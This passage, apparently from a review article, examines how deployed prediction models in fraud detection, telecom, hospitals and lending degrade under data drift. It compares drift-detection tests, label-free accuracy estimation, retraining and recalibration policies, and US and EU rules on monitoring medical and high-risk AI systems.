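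*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested a fraud detector on four successive periods. The fixed model's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and the best retrained version reached 0.22 in the last period, recovering less than a third of the loss. Label shift may explain part of the remaining loss, because F1 tends to fall when fraud becomes rarer. The largest drop came when the fraud rate fell from 3.49% to 3.13%, but a change that small probably explains little of the drop.

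In a third case, retraining made almost no difference. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) describes a risk-assessment model for a field where, according to expert inspectors, new patterns appear from time to time. The researchers trained one model on the first 10,000 cases and tested it on five later batches. Its average F1 was 0.87, the same as for models retrained before each batch. The fixed model did slightly worse on the last two batches, so a longer test might have shown a gain from retraining.

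*From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) follows a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile phone operator, with the same threshold applied over three overlapping six-month periods. In the second period, precision (the share of flagged customers who left) fell sharply, while recall hardly changed. Neither the share of missing values nor a standard index of change in the inputs accounted for the drop. Concept drift could explain it, but so could other changes that those two measures can't detect.

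### Which systems researchers measure

Several of these papers mention how little evidence exists. Ötles and colleagues write that few researchers report how models perform on live data, and Kustitskaya and colleagues found only a few long-term studies of systems like theirs. One reason is that nobody can confirm a model has become less reliable until the outcomes are known, which can take a long time. In fraud detection, customers report some cases within days, but according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) the full set of labels takes weeks to months.

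The existing studies are probably not a representative sample. A hospital whose model still works as expected has little reason to write a paper about it, so declines look more common than they are. But operators may also withdraw or repair a failing system before anyone measures it properly, which makes declines look rarer.

Suppose that 40 of 100 systems get clearly worse and the other 60 do not. Operators withdraw or retrain 20 of the 40 before anyone studies them. Researchers then publish results on half of the remaining 20 and on one in ten of the stable systems. The literature will contain 10 declining systems and 6 stable ones, an apparent failure rate of 63%. If researchers instead publish on a quarter of the stable systems, there will be 15 stable systems alongside the 10 declining ones. The apparent rate will then be 40%, which matches the true rate only because the two biases cancel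 out.

Kopanitsa's study could be biased in either direction. It left out systems that the organization had retrained or given new thresholds, which makes sense for a study of unchanged models. But this removes systems whose operators noticed a problem and fixed it, as well as stable systems that they updated routinely. The study also required enough data after launch for a long-term analysis, which would exclude a system that failed within weeks. All four systems studied declined, but Kopanitsa doesn't report how many the organization had in total, so the share that declined is unknown.

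The silent runs in Michigan and St. Louis are less prone to this problem because the researchers set up the measurement before they could know the result. Both runs showed little or no loss of accuracy, apart from the worse Brier score in Michigan. But both lasted a year or less, and a hospital that can build its own live data pipeline may also maintain its data unusually well.

Many other evaluations of deployed systems measure performance only once. Kopanitsa cites outside researchers who found that a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital records software, performed poorly in routine care. A single measurement can't show whether the model had deteriorated or had never worked well at the hospital where it was tested. To estimate how often deployed models deteriorate, an organization would have to list all its systems at launch and measure each one repeatedly through the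 day it is withdrawn.

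## Trials of monitoring, retraining and recalibration

The most direct way to monitor a deployed model is to compare its predictions with the outcomes once they are known. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) reports this comparison for two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

One of the models flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In its first year, about one in 19 flagged patients had this outcome in a typical month. From February 2021 the figure was one in 136, after the hospital had started to apply the model to a much broader group of patients. In the original group it was still one in 22. Anyone who saw only the overall figure might have retrained a model that worked about as well as before on the patients it was built for.

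The other model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The ratio of actual to predicted readmissions showed no clear trend for two and a half years, but it may have begun to fall in the last year of the study. Davis and colleagues point out that a fall could mean worse calibration or better care, since a hospital that prevents readmissions will have fewer than the model predicts.

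Small samples make outcomes harder to interpret. If a model is right 90% of the time, a weekly check of 100 cases will usually show an accuracy between 84% and 96%. With 1,000 cases the range is 88% to 92%, but a small hospital may need months to collect that many. Operators who can't wait can instead test the inputs for changes or estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence.

### Testing the inputs for a change

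Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared tests for detecting shifts in images. The best one uses the outputs of the deployed classifier instead of the raw pixels:

1. Run the classifier on held-out data from the training distribution and on new data. Record the probability it gives to each of the K classes.
2. For each class, compare the old and new probabilities with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Its statistic is Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|, where F(z) is the share of examples with a probability of at most z.
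3. Raise an alarm if the smallest of the K p-values is below 0.05/K. This adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5% for all K tests together.

A spam filter has only one score to test. Suppose 30% of old messages and 45% of new ones score below 0.2, and no other score has a larger gap, so Z is 0.15. The alarm cutoff is about 0.19 with 100 messages from each period and 0.14 with 200, so only the larger sample would trigger an alarm.

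The table shows how often the test detected simulated shifts in two image collections.

| Size of shift | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 82% | 96% | 100% |

A detectable shift is not always harmful. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs showing objects from one side and tested it on photographs showing them from the other. The shift was easy to detect, but accuracy did not fall. They also found a harmless difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

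One suggested way to find out whether a shift is harmful is to train a second classifier to tell new data from old, then have a person label the examples it scores as most typical of the new data. If the deployed model gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. This takes far fewer labels than checking everything, but the model's accuracy on these examples may be much lower than its overall accuracy.

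False alarms add up when a monitor runs every day. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift at all. One of the detectors was the population stability index (PSI), which is common in credit scoring. It sorts a feature's values into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of old and new data in bin i. With the usual alarm threshold of 0.2, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records, and on 1.6 days on average with 200. This is mostly a matter of arithmetic. With ten bins, random variation alone gives each feature an average PSI of about 9/n for a batch of n records. For 50 records that is 0.18, already close to the threshold, and the dataset has 14 features.

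The KS test raised fewer than one false alarm in 30 days and detected the largest simulated shift on up to 90% of days. Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduces false alarms, but the counts in the detailed results are identical with and without it. Even a single uncorrected test at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, so the uncorrected counts are probably wrong.

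Real data can also shift without harming a model. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) found that 190 of the 428 features in a set of 590,000 online transactions had clearly changed between the first and second halves of the data, but the fraud model's performance did not consistently fall. A test on inputs can also miss a harmful change, because it can't detect pure concept drift.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) aims to reduce alarms about shifts that do not harm performance by monitoring how much different predictive models disagree on new data. It reports few such false alarms. For hospital systems like those Kopanitsa studied, counts of missing and late inputs would be easy to add to any of these tests.

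### Estimating accuracy without labels

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, go a step further and estimate the accuracy itself. Their method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), works as follows:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on held-out labeled data from the training distribution. Suppose it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence threshold t that 90% of those examples exceed. Confidence can be the model's highest class probability or a related measure based on all of its class probabilities.
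3. On new unlabeled data, take the share of examples above t as the estimated accuracy. If 84% exceed it, the estimate is 84%.

The method works as long as the number of examples below the threshold keeps matching the number of errors, even if the threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The simpler alternative uses the model's average confidence as the accuracy estimate. "Living things" and "objects" are two of the BREEDS tests.

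| New data | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected ImageNet photographs and similar sets | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Distorted CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| Living things, familiar types | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| Living things, unfamiliar types | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| Objects, unfamiliar types | 18.3 | 29.9 |

ATC was consistently better, but its errors were largest for unfamiliar types, where an operator would most want a warning. Accuracy can also be easier to estimate than other measures. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that in one test with synthetic shifts, ATC's estimates of sensitivity and precision were off by about 17 points, or 8.5 points when the method treated each class separately.

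No method of this kind can work for every shift. Garg and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on the classifier, the new accuracy can be determined only if the assumptions about the shift determine P(Y | X) in the new setting. In the earlier example, half of the mail is spam, and the word "free" occurs in 40% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail. A filter that rejects every message containing "free" has an error of 32%. Later, the share of messages with "free" rises from 22% to 36.4%. If messages with and without "free" are each as likely to be spam as before, the filter's error is now 28%. If instead spam has grown to 90% of the mail, and "free" is as common within each class as before, the error is 54%. The filter's inputs and outputs are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which error is correct.

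An estimate therefore depends on an assumption that someone has to justify. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most methods assume that P(Y | X) stays the same, and researchers have mainly studied these methods under strong assumptions about where the change comes from. In practice, changes in the population can occur together with faults in the data.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

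*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) describes the decision as a trade-off between the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the model's future performance. The benefit of retraining is the adaptation gain. In the earlier example of a spam filter that received more hard messages, deterioration was 5.4 percentage points but the adaptation gain was only 0.3. If retraining costs as much as 5,000 errors, the new filter must handle about 1.7 million messages to recover that cost. A provider who used the deterioration figure would wrongly expect to break even after about 93,000 messages.

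Dasari tested when to retrain in 3,933 simulated runs on artificial data, network traffic and consumer loans. Each run allowed 5 to 20 retrainings and added artificial concept drift. One policy was to retrain at regular intervals, another was to retrain when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and a third was to retrain when the ADWIN detector found a statistically significant change in the error rate.

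Regular retraining beat retraining triggered by alarms after both sudden and gradual drift, by 8.6 to 16.0 points of accuracy on the artificial data. The threshold policy used up most of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the drift began, while ADWIN tended to miss gradual drift. Retraining triggered by alarms did better only when the data alternated between two patterns.

Delays also mattered. With 20 retrainings spread over 10,000 cases, one was due every 500 cases. When training and deployment took 520 cases, each retraining was still under way when the next was due, so only about half took place.

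Many of these differences disappeared when the model also adjusted itself after every labeled case. In 54 comparisons under that condition, no policy differed from never retraining by a margin Dasari considered practically significant. But the model was a simple linear model and received each correct answer immediately, whereas a bank has to wait to learn whether a loan is repaid.

Better rules for responding to alarms may still work better than retraining on a fixed schedule. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes a policy that uses current signs of drift and performance to learn when to retrain. When labels were delayed, the policy did better than a fixed schedule with equally frequent retraining.

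### Nine years of consumer loans

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, argue that selective intervention can be both cheaper and more stable than retraining every year. They used 1.35 million loans from the American lender LendingClub, issued between 2007 and 2018, of which about 20% ended in default. They trained a gradient boosting model on loans from before 2010 and compared four ways of maintaining it through 2018:

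- leaving it unchanged
- recalibrating it every year, which means fitting a curve that converts its scores to the previous year's default rates without changing the ranking
- retraining it every year on the previous three years of loans
- intervening selectively, depending on how much the inputs had changed and how well the model was performing

The selective policy made no update after a small change in the inputs, recalibrated the model after a moderate change if calibration was poor, and retrained it after a large change. Over the nine years, it retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice.

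Each retraining cost 5 units and each recalibration cost 1. Volatility is the average yearly change in AUROC plus the average yearly change in calibration error, counting rises and falls alike. Downside volatility counts only years in which performance got worse.

| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Downside volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.0321 | 0.0195 | 0 |
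| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.0422 | 0.0240 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.0309 | 0.0138 | 45 |
| Selective | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.0286 | 0.0166 | 12 |

The selective policy did better than yearly retraining on volatility and cost but worse on the other three measures, including downside volatility, which is presumably what most lenders would worry about.

The cost figures also need a correction. By the paper's rule, one retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7 units. The other 5 units reported are probably for the initial training, which the paper doesn't count for the other policies. The saving is therefore somewhat larger than reported.

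The advantage in volatility is much less certain. The 95% intervals overlap almost completely, at 0.026 to 0.069 for the selective policy and 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining. These intervals are also doubtful, because the method shuffles the order of the years, and the interval for the unchanged model doesn't contain that model's own volatility. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the selective policy from 23 candidates using the same nine years. A neighboring candidate with one fewer recalibration had a volatility of 0.0349, worse than leaving the model unchanged.

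On average, yearly retraining raised the model's lead over guessing by about half, from 0.108 to 0.161. The selective policy achieved about 60% of that gain with a single retraining. Some of the gain may come from more data rather than newer data, since LendingClub was still small before 2010 and the original model was trained on far fewer loans.

Recalibration did not improve the ranking, as expected, but it achieved almost 90% of the reduction in calibration error that yearly retraining did, at a fifth of the cost. A lender that mainly needs to forecast total losses might reasonably choose it. Its high volatility suggests that the yearly adjustments partly followed random variation.

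All these policies had an unrealistic advantage because the study assumes that each year's defaults are known as soon as the year ends. Real lenders would have had to recalibrate and retrain with incomplete data on defaults.

### Old data and training for stability

Retraining on recent data assumes that older data do more harm than good. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, using models that predict acute kidney injury in hospital patients in Kansas. They trained one model on data from 2010 and 2011, then a new one for each year from 2012 to 2017.

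With all the available training data, the new models were usually better than the old one. The gain in AUROC grew over time but never exceeded about 0.05. With only a quarter of each year's training data, the old model was better at predicting kidney injury of any severity until 2014. For the most severe injuries, retraining helped little even with more data. These injuries are rare, and a quarter of the 2012 training data would have included only about 34 such patients.

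A combination of the old and new models did best throughout. Zhang and colleagues report that with the full training data, it beat the new model by 0.04 on average and the old one by 0.02 at predicting any injury. These margins imply that the old model was better than the new one, but they also report the opposite, so the two figures may be swapped.

Xiong and colleagues tried to build a model that would need less retraining in the first place. Their method, ADAPT, has three steps:

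1. Fit a separate model to each past year and to the current year.
2. Form weighted mixtures of these models, and keep those that still work reasonably well on held-out current data. These mixtures stand for plausible futures.
3. Choose the model with the smallest loss in the worst of these futures.

They tested it on predicting suicide attempts within a year among mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. To measure aging, they compared each old model with one trained by the same method on the test year:

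loss = (AUROC_new − AUROC_old) / (AUROC_new − 0.5)

If the new model scores 0.80 and the old one 0.77, the loss is 10%. This is an adaptation gain, although the paper calls it degradation.

| Training method | Average AUROC in the training year | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| All data to date, pooled | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM (borrows from similar years) | 0.794 | 6.5% | 18.0% |
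| Latest year only | 0.763 | not stated | over 17% |
| Maximin (guards against the worst past year) | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

The model trained only on the latest year started with a low AUROC and degraded quickly. When the researchers applied the Boston models to patients at Duke University's hospitals, the latest-year model lost 11.5% in two years, while ADAPT lost 2.6%. Maximin had the smallest loss after eight years but was the least accurate at the start, much like the small network that seemed stable on the school portraits.

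These losses don't show that the models' own performance fell. On patients from 2020, ADAPT models trained up to ten years earlier scored between 0.862 and 0.909, above the method's average of 0.815 in the training years, possibly because the later patients were easier to rank.

ADAPT also assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the past and present. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event, such as a new pandemic, would require other measures.

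Some changes are known in advance and can be handled without a new training method. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend that hospitals have a team watch for upcoming changes in software, diagnostic codes and clinical guidelines, so that it can adjust a model's inputs before they take effect. This could have prevented the problem with the new kidney formula in the insurance data.

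### What retraining can break

Retraining requires recent labels, but the newest cases often don't have them yet. If a lender trained on last month's loans and counted every loan that had not yet defaulted as good, the new model would learn that recent loans are safe. Self-labeling, which uses the old model's predictions as labels, avoids the wait but copies that model's mistakes.

A useful model can also spoil its own training data, as with the blood pressure alerts described earlier. Davis, Walsh and Matheny reported that Vanderbilt planned to retrain its suicide-risk model on more recent data, which may have the same problem. They wrote that hospitals need better methods to distinguish a model's effect on its data from a real shift.

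Licenses for commercial models may forbid hospitals from recalibrating or retraining them, in which case a hospital has to wait for the owner's next version or turn the model off. A new version can also change what a score of 70% usually means, so staff may have to relearn how to interpret it. One surgical risk calculator displays a banner about recent updates.

### Rules on monitoring and updating

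In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the Food and Drug Administration approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining on new data, and how it will test them. It can then make those changes without submitting a new application each time. Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices.

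The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and review data on their devices after sale. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor performance throughout a system's lifetime. A substantial modification will require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment will not count as substantial. Providers of these systems will also have to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Neither law specifies how far accuracy may fall before a manufacturer has to retrain a model.
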